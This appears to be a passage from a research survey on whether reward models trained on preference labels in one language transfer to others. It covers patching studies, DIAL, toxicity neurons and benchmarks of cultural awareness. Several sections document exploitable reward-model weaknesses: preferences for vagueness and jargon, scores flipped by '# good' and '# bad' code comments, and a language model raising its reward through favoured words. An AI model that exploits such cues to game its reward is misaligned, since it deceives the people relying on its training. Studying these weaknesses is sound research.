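The English words in the middle layers might reflect how the model stores content, or only which language it is preparing to write. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used activation patching to separate these two possibilities. They collected passages that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, for example well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They copied the hidden state of the last token from the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the state from a successful prompt about an unrelated passage.

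In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying had little effect before layer 15. Between layers 15 and 16, the output switched to English. Copying at layer 15 raised the output's overlap with the correct English translation by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and copying at layer 16 raised it by 28.5. The unrelated passage produced almost the same gains, so the copied state at layer 16 pushed the output towards English but added no detectable information about the passage. At layer 17, the matching passage began to produce larger gains than the unrelated one.

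Reading comprehension gave the clearest result for content. Qian and Scherrer took questions that the model answered wrongly in one language and correctly in another, and copied the hidden state from the correct run into the incorrect one. Accuracy was 22% when they copied the state at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. When they copied states from unrelated questions, accuracy stayed at about 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Two other models showed the same order.

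| Model | English default appears (layer) | Content appears (layer) | Specific output language settles (layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B (34 layers) | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers) | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Llama's stages are less distinct because the changes were gradual. Qian and Scherrer describe the default as English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script. The logit lens shows Latin letters becoming more probable at about the same layer as English words, while Cyrillic and Chinese characters remain improbable until about layer 24.

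This may explain why Dumas and colleagues found the output language so early. Their donor prompt asked for Italian, also a well-resourced language in Latin script, so layers 12 to 16 of their model may have carried this default rather than a final choice of Italian. The order may also depend on the task, as Dumas and colleagues report that parallel work on factual questions found that the concept came before the language.

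The default to English is about what the model is preparing to write. It appears one layer before the content, but that doesn't mean the content is stored in English, and patching the last token can't show what the model represents at other positions. Adding one fixed vector reproduced the switch to English. Similarly, Chang and colleagues could change the language of XLM-R's predictions by moving hidden states from one language's mean to another's. So some of the English seen with the logit lens may be a removable shift added to content that the languages share.

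### What each possibility predicts for preference labels

If the shared space is neutral, labels from any language that the model reads well should serve about equally. If it leans towards English, English labels should transfer best. These predictions depend, however, on what leaning towards English means. Suppose that a response with shared content $s$ has the hidden state

$$h = s + \mu_L + \varepsilon,$$

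where $\mu_L$ is the mean for language $L$ and $\varepsilon$ is the error the model makes in extracting the content from text in that language. The difference between two responses in the same language is then

$$r_1 - r_2 = w \cdot (s_1 - s_2) + w \cdot (\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2).$$

If the lean toward English affects only location, placing every concept nearer to English words, it adds the same amount to both responses and cancels when they are compared. The reward model then learns the same $w$ from Korean labels as from English ones. Most of the logit lens evidence concerns location, because it shows which words a hidden state lies nearest to. On its own, this evidence gives little reason to expect English labels to transfer better.

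If the model makes smaller extraction errors on English text, it can learn $w$ more precisely from English labels, and those labels will transfer better even if the space is neutral. It will also rank English responses more accurately, whatever language the labels are in. Schut and colleagues' steering results and the lower accuracy of reward models in languages with less text could both reflect such a difference in errors.

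The lean toward English would matter more if the shared space dropped distinctions that English doesn't mark. Korean verb endings express different degrees of formality, and a reader may strongly prefer one of two answers that would be identical in English. If the middle layers lost this difference, the reward model could not learn the preference from Korean labels through the shared space. It could not learn it from English labels either, since English responses don't vary in this way. Dumas and colleagues didn't test concepts specific to one language. They mention "Waldeinsamkeit", a German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods, as an example that remains to be studied.

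The reward experiments can't yet distinguish these possibilities. Wu and colleagues found that English labels worked best for choosing among summaries, but English also had nearly twice as many labels as each of the other languages. A fairer test would use the same pairs of human-written responses in each language, with equal numbers of labels from native speakers. If English labels still transferred best to Korean, researchers could compare languages that the model reads equally well, to separate the effect of extraction accuracy from that of a bias towards English.

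Even if language models represent nouns independently of language, that would not be enough to establish premise 2. Most of the patching experiments concern single words, usually concrete nouns, while a reward model must judge whole responses. A reward model also normally computes its score from the last layer, where the choice of language is most prominent, rather than the middle layers, where representations of different languages are most alike. It can transfer only if shared information about the response reaches the last layer, or if preference training changes the later layers so that it does.

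## Whether reward models rely on what the languages share

Few researchers have checked how similar a reward model's hidden states are across languages at the last layer, where it computes its score. Hong and colleagues measured this similarity for the same text in five languages. The reward models whose hidden states were most similar across languages were not the ones that ranked responses best.

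### When greater similarity doesn't help

Their texts came from BeleBele, a reading-comprehension dataset with the same passages in many languages. They ran the English, Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese versions of a passage through a reward model and stacked the five last hidden states into a matrix with five rows. Such a matrix has five singular values, $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_5$, which measure how far the rows extend along five perpendicular directions, largest first. The measure is the first value's share of the total:

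$$f = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2+\sigma_3+\sigma_4+\sigma_5}.$$

Five identical vectors extend along only one direction, so $f$ is 1. Five vectors of equal length at right angles to one another extend equally along all five, so $f$ is 0.2. Between these extremes, if the vectors have equal length and every two of them have the same cosine $c$, then

$$f = \frac{\sqrt{1+4c}}{\sqrt{1+4c}+4\sqrt{1-c}},$$

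which is 0.38 for a cosine of 0.5 and 0.63 for a cosine of 0.9.

The English-trained reward models stayed closest to the starting model on this measure. The Korean-trained ones moved furthest from it and represented the five languages most alike, especially when the starting model was Llama. Hong and colleagues conclude that a reward model transfers well when training preserves the starting model's representations, and that English labels change them least.

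The evidence that the Korean-trained models transferred worse is weaker than this suggests. The main comparison tests them only on Korean, where they score 4.3 points below the English-trained models with either starting model. With Llama, Korean and Spanish tie for the smallest gap of the four languages, even though the Korean-trained model had made the languages most alike. The comparison between starting models fits the explanation better. Non-English labels made the languages more alike in Llama than in Qwen and also lowered accuracy more (4.8 points on average, against 3.2), but this compares only two models.

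A high $f$ might not help a reward model transfer between languages. The measure only compares versions of the same passage, so a network that turned every text in every language into the same vector would get a perfect 1 but be unable to rank anything. Transfer depends on whether a passage lies closer to its translation than to unrelated passages. Hidden states that point in opposite directions can also give $f = 1$, because flipping a vector's sign doesn't change the singular values. If the English state is $h$ and the Korean one is $-h$, and the output has no constant term, a passage that scores 3 in English scores −3 in Korean.

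A rise in $f$ may also be a side effect of training the model to output a single number. Only the part of the last hidden state that lies along the output vector $w$ affects the score, so training puts little pressure on the model to keep texts distinct in other directions. Texts might then be close together at the last layer even if the middle layers change little. The link to accuracy is also only a correlation. The non-English labels came with machine-translated text, which could have both disturbed the network more and made its judgments worse, without either effect causing the other.

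Hong and colleagues also argue that the starting models' representations are worth preserving because those models handle different languages similarly. They compared the lengths of the vectors that a model stores for each language's tokens and found similar distributions across languages in Llama and Qwen, but not in two models pretrained on one language. This is weak support because vectors for unrelated words can have the same length.

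### Pulling the languages together during training

A better test would change how much the languages share and measure the effect on ranking. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* comes close to this with a training method called DIAL. The experiments used the small model Gemma-2b and pairs of answers to questions on three Reddit forums: legal advice, science, and simple explanations. The labelled training pairs were in English. The model also trained on unlabelled answers in Korean, Thai or Chinese, with an extra loss that pulled its hidden states for these answers towards those for the English ones.

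The extra loss depends on a second small network, the critic, which assigns a number $d(h)$ to each hidden state. The critic learns to make the average number for English as much higher than the average for Korean as it can:

$$W = \max_d \big[\text{mean } d(h_{\text{English}}) - \text{mean } d(h_{\text{Korean}})\big].$$

A penalty keeps $d$ from changing by more than about one unit per unit of distance, since otherwise the critic could widen the gap just by multiplying its numbers. With that limit, $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the points of one cloud to turn it into the other. If the Korean states were the English ones shifted by 3 units, $W$ would be 3. The reward model then trains to reduce

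$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big) + \lambda W,$$

where the first term uses only English pairs and $\lambda$ is a small weight. The critic and the reward model take turns, one trying to tell the languages apart and the other trying to make that impossible.

The loss compares the English and Korean sets of representations as wholes, so it doesn't require pairing each Korean answer with its English counterpart. But the unlabelled texts were machine translations of the same forums, so the two sets matched unusually well in content. Ordinary Korean text would cover different topics, and forcing its representations to match the English ones could erase real differences.

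The next table gives pairwise accuracy in percent, averaged over the three forums. The untuned model had no reward output, so it received a prompt to reason and choose the better answer.

| Test language | Untuned model | English labels only | English labels with DIAL | Labels in the test language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 57 | 61 | 66 | 66 |
| Thai | 56 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Chinese | 55 | 63 | 66 | 66 |

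Across the nine combinations of forum and language, DIAL raised average accuracy from 62% to 66%, as high as with labels translated into the test language. The largest gain was on Korean legal advice, from 60% to 68%. Accuracy did not improve on Chinese simple explanations, but there the English labels already worked as well as the translated ones.

To raise accuracy, DIAL must have changed how the representations of Korean answers differ from one another along the direction that determines the reward. Shifting them all by the same amount toward the English ones can't have been enough, since that leaves the order of every pair unchanged. So ordinary training on English labels had left that direction only partly shared between the two languages.

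One control tested whether the model had simply benefited from more Korean text. It was trained on the same English labels and also to predict the next word of the target-language text, and it averaged 62%, no better than English labels alone. Another control, which kept training the word-predicting output as Yang and colleagues did, averaged 61%. This is some evidence against the idea that transfer works because representations are preserved, but this second control was trained to generate only English and may not have preserved much about Korean.

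Scores still differed between languages when reward models were trained on labels in the test language. A reward model trained on English labels from the same forums averaged 73% on the original English posts, while those for Korean, Thai and Chinese scored about 66%. The remaining gap probably comes from translation errors or from a small model's weaker grasp of those languages.

A plot of the hidden states at several stages of training shows roughly how this happened for Korean legal advice. At the start, English and Korean formed separate groups, with preferred and dispreferred answers mixed within each. Training on English labels alone separated preferred from dispreferred answers in English but not in Korean. With DIAL, preferred answers in the two languages ended up near each other, as did dispreferred ones. The mixed starting point does not rule out a ready-made preference concept,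 because the plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two, and a preference direction that accounted for little of the variation could easily be lost.

A score learned in one language can also fail badly in another even when the clouds match. Suppose good English answers lie at $+1$ on a line and bad ones at $-1$, while in Korean the positions are reversed. The clouds coincide, so $W$ is zero, but a score that ranks every English pair correctly ranks every Korean pair wrongly. According to the paper, the target error is at most the source error plus $\tfrac{K}{2}W$, where $K$ limits how fast the score can change. If $W$ measures the distance between hidden states, as it does in DIAL, this example violates the bound, because the proof drops the information about which response people preferred.

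The paper's discussion of limitations describes a similar failure in a toy task, where the model must pick the odd item out of five foods. A model trained on lists of fruit with one other food can learn either to find the odd item or to pick whatever isn't a fruit. On lists based on another kind of food, the model was right 32% of the time after ordinary training and 56% after DIAL, compared with 20% for guessing. So matching often favoured the general rule. But if the training lists were fruit with one vegetable and the new lists were vegetables with one fruit, the network could match the two sets of representations by treating vegetables as fruit, and keep applying the wrong rule.

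The paper attributes DIAL's success to preferences expressing concepts that don't depend on the domain. The accuracy figures don't establish this, because making the model's representations of the languages more similar should also help the animal rule transfer. Training with DIAL on an arbitrary rule of similar difficulty would show whether real preferences benefit more.

### Neurons for toxic text in several languages

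The most detailed account of a mechanism comes from a study of toxic language. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained language models to avoid insults, obscenity and the like using only English data. They had 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic continuation and a preferred non-toxic one. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model itself and needs no separate reward model. In effect it applies the usual pairwise loss to an implicit score,

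$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model it started from. A continuation has a high score if training has made it more probable.

Li and colleagues then gave the models about 1,000 prompts designed to elicit toxic text, in each of 17 languages. They sampled 25 continuations per prompt and rated them with an automatic scorer, Perspective API. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, averaged over the languages. For five other models, it started between 46% and 64% and fell to between 6% and 23%. The larger models improved less, probably because they were trained using only small adapters and not all the weights. The text also became somewhat less predictable as a continuation of the prompt, which is unsurprising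 when the prompt is abusive.

To explain the transfer, they looked at the neurons of mGPT. Each layer contains a block that adds a sum of vectors to the hidden state:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = g(k_j \cdot h).$$

If the hidden state points in a similar direction to neuron $j$'s key vector $k_j$, the activation $a_j$ is large and the neuron adds a large multiple of its value vector $v_j$. The function $g$ passes positive values and mostly suppresses negative ones. A neuron can therefore be multilingual in two ways. Text in many languages can activate it, and its value vector can make words in many languages more probable.

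Li and colleagues trained a probe on English comments to separate toxic from non-toxic text. The probe was right 94.3% of the time, though about 90% of the comments were non-toxic, so always answering "non-toxic" would have done nearly as well. They took the 100 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons whose value vectors were closest in direction to the probe, and kept the 36 that were active when the model continued toxic English prompts.

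Many of these neurons were multilingual in both ways. One promoted words for sex in English, Spanish, French, Italian and Russian, among other languages. Toxic prompts in many languages activated the neurons before DPO, and the neurons' average activation fell in every language afterwards. When Li and colleagues directly lowered the activations of all 36 neurons, the average toxicity score over the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising the activations of four neurons related to sex made continuations of "I want to" obscene in English, Chinese, French and Spanish.

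This is causal evidence that features found with English text affect output in other languages. It doesn't quite establish that DPO works through those 36 neurons, because training changed all of mGPT's weights and the drop in activation could be one of many effects. Restoring the old activations after DPO and checking whether toxic output in Korean returns would test that directly. Lowering the activations of 36 randomly chosen active neurons would show how much of the reduction in toxicity comes from disturbing the model in general.

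The list of neurons looks more like a collection of ordinary topics than a single concept of toxicity. Li and colleagues label some value vectors as sexual content and others as propaganda, crime or political controversy, while at least a third have no recognisable theme. One neuron in the sexual group mostly promotes words for "woman", "girl" and "female". If a model learned from English labels to turn down many such features, and each was shared between languages, the training would transfer as the learned weighting account predicts. This doesn't rule out the pre-existing concept account, because the search covered individual neurons and would have missed a concept spread thinly over thousands of them.

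Detoxification worked better in some languages than in others. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Li and colleagues tried to predict these differences from sentence retrieval. For 200 prompts available in every language, they compared the hidden states of each non-English prompt with those of the English prompts, checked whether the nearest English prompt was its translation, and averaged the accuracy over all layers. Across languages, retrieval accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the percentage drop in toxicity. For three other models, the correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.78.

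Retrieval measures something different from $f$, so this result need not contradict what Hong and colleagues found. If every prompt had nearly the same hidden state, $f$ would be close to 1, while retrieval accuracy would fall to about one in 200. Retrieval accuracy is high when a model keeps translations together and other texts apart, which transfer also needs. But this arrangement may not cause the transfer. The languages with high retrieval accuracy are mostly Romance and Germanic, which share an alphabet and many words with English, and the languages with the smallest drops in toxicity had the least text in mGPT's pretraining.

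The finding may not extend to preferences in general, because toxicity is probably an easy case. It can often be recognized from single words, and a neuron that promotes obscene words can be multilingual without representing anything about the quality of an answer. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models to refuse malicious requests transferred poorly, even to Chinese, and in which preference tuning on mostly English data made question answering in other languages worse. DPO also changes the probabilities of words, whereas a reward model outputs a single score at the end of a response. Both could use the same shared features, but nobody has checked whether the toxicity neurons affect a reward model's score.

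### What is missing from reward models

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have patched or probed a reward model across languages. The closest work, *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), was done in English. It adapts to reward models several methods for examining language models, and tries them on ArmoRM and Skywork's Llama-based model. The simplest is a logit lens that applies the output vector $w$, instead of the vectors for words, to a middle-layer state.

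In the Skywork model, the gap between the scores of the better and the worse response reached half its final size only after about 90% of the layers. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 objectives, it did so after 64% to 78%, depending on the type of question. The score therefore seems to form after the middle layers, where the languages are most alike, which would count against premise 2. But $w$ fits the last layer, and earlier layers may hold the same judgment along other directions, where this lens can't detect it.

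Activation patching suggests that the middle layers hold information important to the score. Nadaf replaced the output of one component at a time with its output for the other response in the pair. Replacing the late components, which contribute most to the score directly, had almost no effect. For a pair that differed in correctness, the largest effects in the Skywork model came from layers 9, 11 and 14 of 32. Over the three types of question tested, the rank correlation between a component's direct contribution and its effect under patching averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Each test used a single pair of responses, so the exact layers are unreliable, but the results are a good reason not to locate a preference by direct contributions alone.

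Concept vectors also need careful interpretation. In the Skywork model, the vector for helpfulness had a cosine of 0.29 with $w$, slightly lower than the vectors for agreement (0.34) and verbosity (0.32). The vectors for confidence and hedging both had positive cosines of about 0.25, even though the two concepts are close to opposites. These vectors probably share some component that has little to do with either concept, such as a difference in style between the two sets of examples. Similarly, a vector built from English and Korean examples could seem to capture a shared preference when it actually captures a shared habit of the people or models that wrote the examples.

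The missing experiment should be feasible, because Zhou and colleagues have already scored translated responses with the same Skywork model. Patching the last hidden state would be uninformative, because the Korean response would then receive the English score. The patch has to be made at an earlier layer, and probably not a late one, because Körner and colleagues could not reliably transfer a concept between languages after about layer 14 of their small language model.

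One could take two English answers of equal length, one with the correct dose of a painkiller and one with a wrong dose, and record the difference between their middle-layer states. If the reward model uses shared features, adding that difference to a Korean answer with the wrong dose should raise its score. The test would need a control that adds the difference from an unrelated English pair, such as a correct and an incorrect date for a battle, much as Qian and Scherrer compared matching passages with unrelated ones. If only the matching difference raised the Korean score, the reward model would be using shared information about the dose. If the unrelated difference raised it just as much, the two languages would share something more general, perhaps a feature for correctness. To make the case for a preference concept, differences in politeness or clarity would also have to raise the score,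 without carrying along a cue such as length or a confident tone.

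## Surface cues and translated labels as other explanations

The surface cue account challenges premise 3, that the shared features represent what people prefer. Length, numbered lists, refusals and flattery all survive translation, so a reward model that relied on these cues would also transfer well.

### Length and vocabulary

Wu and colleagues compared their reward models with a rule that considers only length. For dialogue, the rule always picks the longer reply, or always the shorter one, depending on which worked better on the training pairs. The dialogue reward models were sometimes less accurate than this rule. They also agreed with it on 72.6% of pairs, whereas they would have agreed on 56.6% if the accuracies were the same but the mistakes were unrelated. This suggests that the reward models relied partly on length.

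The comparison may overstate their reliance on length, because people often disagree about which reply is better. When a label goes against the majority view, a reward model and a length rule that both follow the majority will agree with each other and both count as wrong. Suppose each label matches the majority view 77% of the time. Two raters would then agree on about 65% of pairs, similar to the 63% and 66% that Wu and colleagues quote from other dialogue studies. A rule that agrees with 68% of these labels matches the majority view on a share $q$ of pairs, where

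$$0.77\,q + 0.23\,(1-q) = 0.68,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.83$. Two such rules with unrelated mistakes agree on $0.83^2 + 0.17^2$, or about 72%, of pairs. Noisy labels alone could therefore produce roughly the observed agreement. On these assumptions, however, length alone predicts the majority's choice in 83% of pairs, so a reward model that followed quality and one that followed length would mostly make the same choices. These dialogue data can't tell them apart.

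Wu and colleagues tested whether reward models' scores for summaries depend on particular words. They fitted a linear regression that predicts a reward model's score from how often each word occurs. The regression explained 65% of the variation in scores ($R^2 = 0.65$) when the reward model scored text in the language it was trained on, and 63% ($R^2 = 0.63$) when it scored text in another language.

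A reward model trained in another language sometimes works better than one trained in the language model's own language. "Reuse Your Rewards" suggests this may be because a reward model picks up quirks tied to the words of its training language, and transfer removes their effect. For example, if a Russian reward model favours certain Russian words, a Russian language model can raise its reward by using them. A Spanish reward model is unlikely to favour the same words, so the language model has less to exploit.

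A difference of 0.02 is weak support for this. The values are also hard to interpret, because word counts reflect a summary's content and length as well as any quirks, and a regression with thousands of word counts can fit a lot of variation by chance. Wu and colleagues also point out that foreign reward models beat native ones less often when the target-language reward model is the judge. But that judge appears to be the same model that picked the native summaries. If so, its picks from the 64 candidates would score highest whether or not it had any quirks.

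Even if the inference is right, translation removes only cues tied to particular words. It leaves length, layout and tone, the cues that cast doubt on premise 3.

### Cues that reward models like more than people do

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features that language models tend to overuse: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote answers to strengthen each feature, then rewrote the results to remove it. Comparing the two rewritten versions avoids mistaking a general effect of rewriting for an effect of the feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models trained on a public preference dataset from Skywork.

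The reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs overall. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than guessing. They favoured vague answers far more often than people did. In one of the paper's examples, a specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while a vague one mentions weight, body composition, health and well-being without explaining any of them.

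With lists, however, people usually shared the reward models' preference. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs, so a reward model that favours lists may be following a real human preference. Across all five features, the average correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

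The training data may explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response used a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Training seems to have turned a slight preference for jargon into a strong one, much as the labels in the earlier animal example gave weight to an arbitrary feature.

All the questions were in English, so it is an inference that these biases transfer to other languages. The inference is fairly safe for lists and vagueness, since translating an answer into Korean would preserve both. Translating the same pairs and scoring them with the same reward models would test it directly.

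Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to remove the biases. They took training pairs in which neither response showed a given feature, rewrote the rejected response to add it, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. Average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

This counts somewhat against the surface cue account, because the reward models ranked RewardBench pairs equally well after they came to rely less on jargon and vagueness. It is weaker evidence about length, because the retraining changed the models' reliance on length only a little. It also means that a high score on RewardBench, or on a translation of it, does not show that a reward model is free of these biases.

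### Rewording without changing the language

If a reward model's score depended only on meaning, rewording two English answers would not change which one scored higher. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested this in *reWordBench* by altering RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. The table gives the pairwise accuracy of three conventional reward models before and after four of these changes.

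| Change | Skywork (Llama, 8B) | URM (Llama, 8B) | InternLM (20B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-70B | 91% → 75% | 85% → 73% | 88% → 80% |
| Translation into Spanish and back, five times | 90% → 75% | 85% → 73% | 88% → 74% |
| Answer formats swapped in maths pairs | 95% → 73% | 98% → 91% | 94% → 95% |
| Letters of the prompt shifted by two places | 91% → 60% | 87% → 64% | 92% → 65% |

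The first two changes keep the text in English and are meant to preserve its meaning, but they caused Skywork's model to rank at least 15% of pairs differently. The model's success in other languages therefore can't depend on meaning alone, unless the rewording changed what the answers said.

There is some reason to suspect that rewording the answers also changed their quality. An automatic paraphrase can blur a detail that makes one answer better, and five rounds of translation can introduce errors. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, Skywork's Llama-based model lost only about two points between English and Italian chat, even though translation replaces nearly every word. If the model relied heavily on exact wording, it should have lost more points.

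A second experiment helps separate these explanations. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues trained a reward model to give a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ similar scores, by minimising the average of

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

where $s$ is the rating in the training data and $\alpha$ is 10. They compared it with a model trained without the second term. On paraphrased safety pairs, the ordinary model lost 11.8 points and the regularised one 3.9. On ordinary chat, the losses were 5.0 and 1.4 points. Much of the ordinary model's loss was therefore avoidable and came from its sensitivity to wording. On trick chat questions, the two models lost nearly the same amount (6.6 and 6.4 points), perhaps because the paraphrases had blurred the small differences on which those questions depend.

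Training on paraphrases also made the reward model more robust to other changes, such as typing errors. Replacing $\tilde y$ with a translation, and $x$ with the translated prompt, would similarly train the model to give the same score across languages.

Paraphrase tests can miss the cues that matter most for transfer. Llama was instructed to keep the text's style, so a long, vague answer would usually stay long and vague. A reward model that scored answers only by length might pass the paraphrase test and also transfer well to Korean.

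Shifting the letters of the prompt makes the question hard to read but leaves both answers intact. Six of the seven conventional reward models still ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs correctly, while the seventh fell to 19%. The six may have partly decoded the prompt. If they didn't, they were ranking answers without knowing the question, which is possible if better answers share recognisable features, such as their length or the wording of a refusal.

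### Labels inherited from English

Most multilingual tests of reward models assume that people would prefer the same answers in every language. For example, the translated versions of RewardBench by Hong and colleagues and Gureja and colleagues keep the preference labels from the English original.

Gureja and colleagues reduced this problem by filtering the translated prompts. M-RewardBench is missing 62 of the original benchmark's 358 ordinary chat prompts and 49 of its 456 trick questions, but only four of its 740 safety prompts and one of its 1,431 reasoning prompts. Half of the remaining prompts are about reasoning. The filter made the inherited labels more trustworthy, but it also removed many of the prompts on which speakers of different languages might disagree.

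The Seahorse and OpenAssistant labels that Wu, Balashankar and colleagues used don't have this problem, because people rated the text in each language separately. But these labels don't show what happens when preferences differ between language groups. The summaries come from different collections depending on the language, with news articles in some and how-to guides in others. Researchers can't tell whether two language groups would disagree unless both rate the same pair. Readers in different cultures also probably agree fairly well about what makes a good summary.

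### Ignoring the language without ignoring the culture

An invented example helps separate the two. Someone asks for help declining a dinner invitation, and a reward model compares two replies. The direct one reads "I'm sorry, I can't come", and the indirect one reads "That evening might be a little difficult". Suppose hosts in Chicago prefer the direct reply and hosts in Seoul prefer the indirect one. If the request states where the host lives, the better reply is:

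| Language of the request and replies | Host in Chicago | Host in Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| English | Direct | Indirect |
| Korean | Direct | Indirect |

Translating a case moves it from one row to the other and should not change the choice, but changing the host moves it from one column to the other and should change the choice. The ideal reward model's choice therefore depends on the culture of the host and not on the language of the text.

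Two faulty reward models each get half of these cases right. The first has learned from American labels to prefer the direct reply everywhere, so it satisfies order invariance but is wrong about every host in Seoul. The second uses language as a substitute for culture, so it prefers the direct reply in English and the indirect one in Korean. It is wrong about hosts in Seoul when the text is in English and about hosts in Chicago when the text is in Korean. A test of consistency between languages would detect only the second model's fault.

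If the request doesn't mention where the host lives, its language is useful evidence. A request in Korean probably concerns a Korean-speaking host, so the better guess is the indirect reply in Korean and the direct one in English. A reward model that made the same choice in both languages would therefore be wrong in one of them, but a benchmark with inherited labels would count a change of choice as a mistake. Some of the reversals that Gureja and colleagues found, which were mostly in chat, could be justified changes of this kind.

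Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built CARB, a benchmark that tests reward models' sensitivity to culture. It has 8,576 prompts for ten cultures, each with its own language, on everyday knowledge, values, safety and idioms. The reward model must pick the best of four responses, so guessing yields 25%. The best conventional reward model, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma-based model from Skywork, averaged 73.0% accuracy, ranging from 67.6% for Arabic to 78.1% for German, with 75.9% for English. Value questions, adapted from the World Values Survey, were the hardest for the reward models.

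These figures show that a reward model can recognise a good deal of culture-specific content. They tell us less about preferences, because CARB's labels come from how the responses were written, not from asking people in each culture which response they liked. Language models wrote the better responses using accurate notes about the culture and the worse ones using deliberately mismatched notes. Annotators checked 200 sets of responses per culture and agreed with each other more than 80% of the time. A response based on the wrong country's customs is usually worse, but a reward model could learn to reject it as factually wrong without learning what anyone prefers.

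Zhang and colleagues also varied culture and language separately, much as in the dinner example. They took 100 responses each for the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish cultures and made four kinds of change. One replaced the central cultural fact but kept the name of the culture. The others removed the name, translated the response, or reworded it. If a reward model's scores reflect cultural content, they should change most when the cultural fact is replaced. This was true of only the most accurate of the five conventional reward models they tested. The scores of the other four changed more in response to the superficial changes.

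Accuracy on inherited labels is also a poor predictor of how well a reward model will help with cultural tasks. Zhang and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of the same language model by reinforcement learning, then tested the copies on cultural questions. Accuracy on CARB explained more than 60% of the variation in performance, while accuracy on M-RewardBench explained less than 10%. GPT-4o graded some of the answers, which could have affected the result, but the difference is large.

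Additional labels can improve a reward model's cultural accuracy without improving its general judgment much. Zhang and colleagues retrained RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reward model that reasons in writing, on preference data that included cultural examples. Its accuracy on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB rose from 54.6% to 75.5%. On the same languages in M-RewardBench, it rose only from 77.8% to 79.2%. A reward model can evidently do well on translated English preferences and still have much room to improve on examples from other cultures. Some of the gain on CARB may have occurred because the new training data resembled the test.

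### What surface cues leave unexplained

Length and tone do little to distinguish working code from faulty code. Hong and colleagues treat the reasoning category as a test of generalisation because it covers mathematics and several programming languages. With 3B starting models, English labels beat translated ones by 3.2 to 26.7 points in this category and by 0.2 to 4.5 points on safety prompts.

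These gains are weaker evidence against surface cues than they seem. Both kinds of training data contain the same pairs, so both reward models can learn any cue that remains after translation, and such a cue can't easily explain the difference between them. Damage from translation is a more likely cause, and it probably also accounts for much of the overall advantage of English labels. With Qwen2.5-7B, the English-trained reward model did worse on reasoning than the target-language one by 5.1 points in Spanish and 3.4 in Italian, though it did 3.3 points better in Korean. It still did better on safety in those languages, by 1.5 to 3.1 points.

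Overall accuracy is more relevant to whether surface cues are enough to explain the transfer. The English-trained 7B model ranked between 71% and 76% of reasoning pairs correctly in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. Chance would give 50%, so the model was detecting some difference between the better and worse responses. For mathematics, that could include the format of the answer. In every RewardBench maths pair, the better response puts its final answer in a box written in LaTeX (a typesetting language), while the worse one puts it under a heading marked "# Answer". Translation would probably preserve these formats.

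The swapped-format test in *reWordBench* measures how much response format matters in English. When the two responses exchanged formats, the accuracy of Skywork's Llama-based model fell from 95% to 73%, so format decided at least a fifth of its choices. But a model that relied only on format would have fallen to about 5%. URM lost only 7 or 8 points and InternLM's model lost none, so both must have relied mostly on something else.

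Code is a less convincing case. When Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues added the comment "# bad" to each line of the working program and "# good" to each line of the faulty one, the accuracy of Skywork's model fell from 93% to 22%. Adding "# bad" to both programs made almost no difference. The comments apparently affected the model's scores more than whether the code worked. The test is somewhat unfair, since a person might also dislike a working program covered in such comments, but it shows that a model can be highly accurate on code without judging correctness robustly.

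On safety prompts, a refusal can serve as a surface cue, because it is often the better response and is easy to recognise in any language. A reward model that always preferred refusals would fail on the RewardBench prompts that a model should answer. One that preferred refusals when the prompt contained dangerous-sounding words would do better, and such words usually have translations. The English-trained 7B model's 86% to 91% accuracy on safety prompts in the four languages is therefore compatible with a fairly crude rule.

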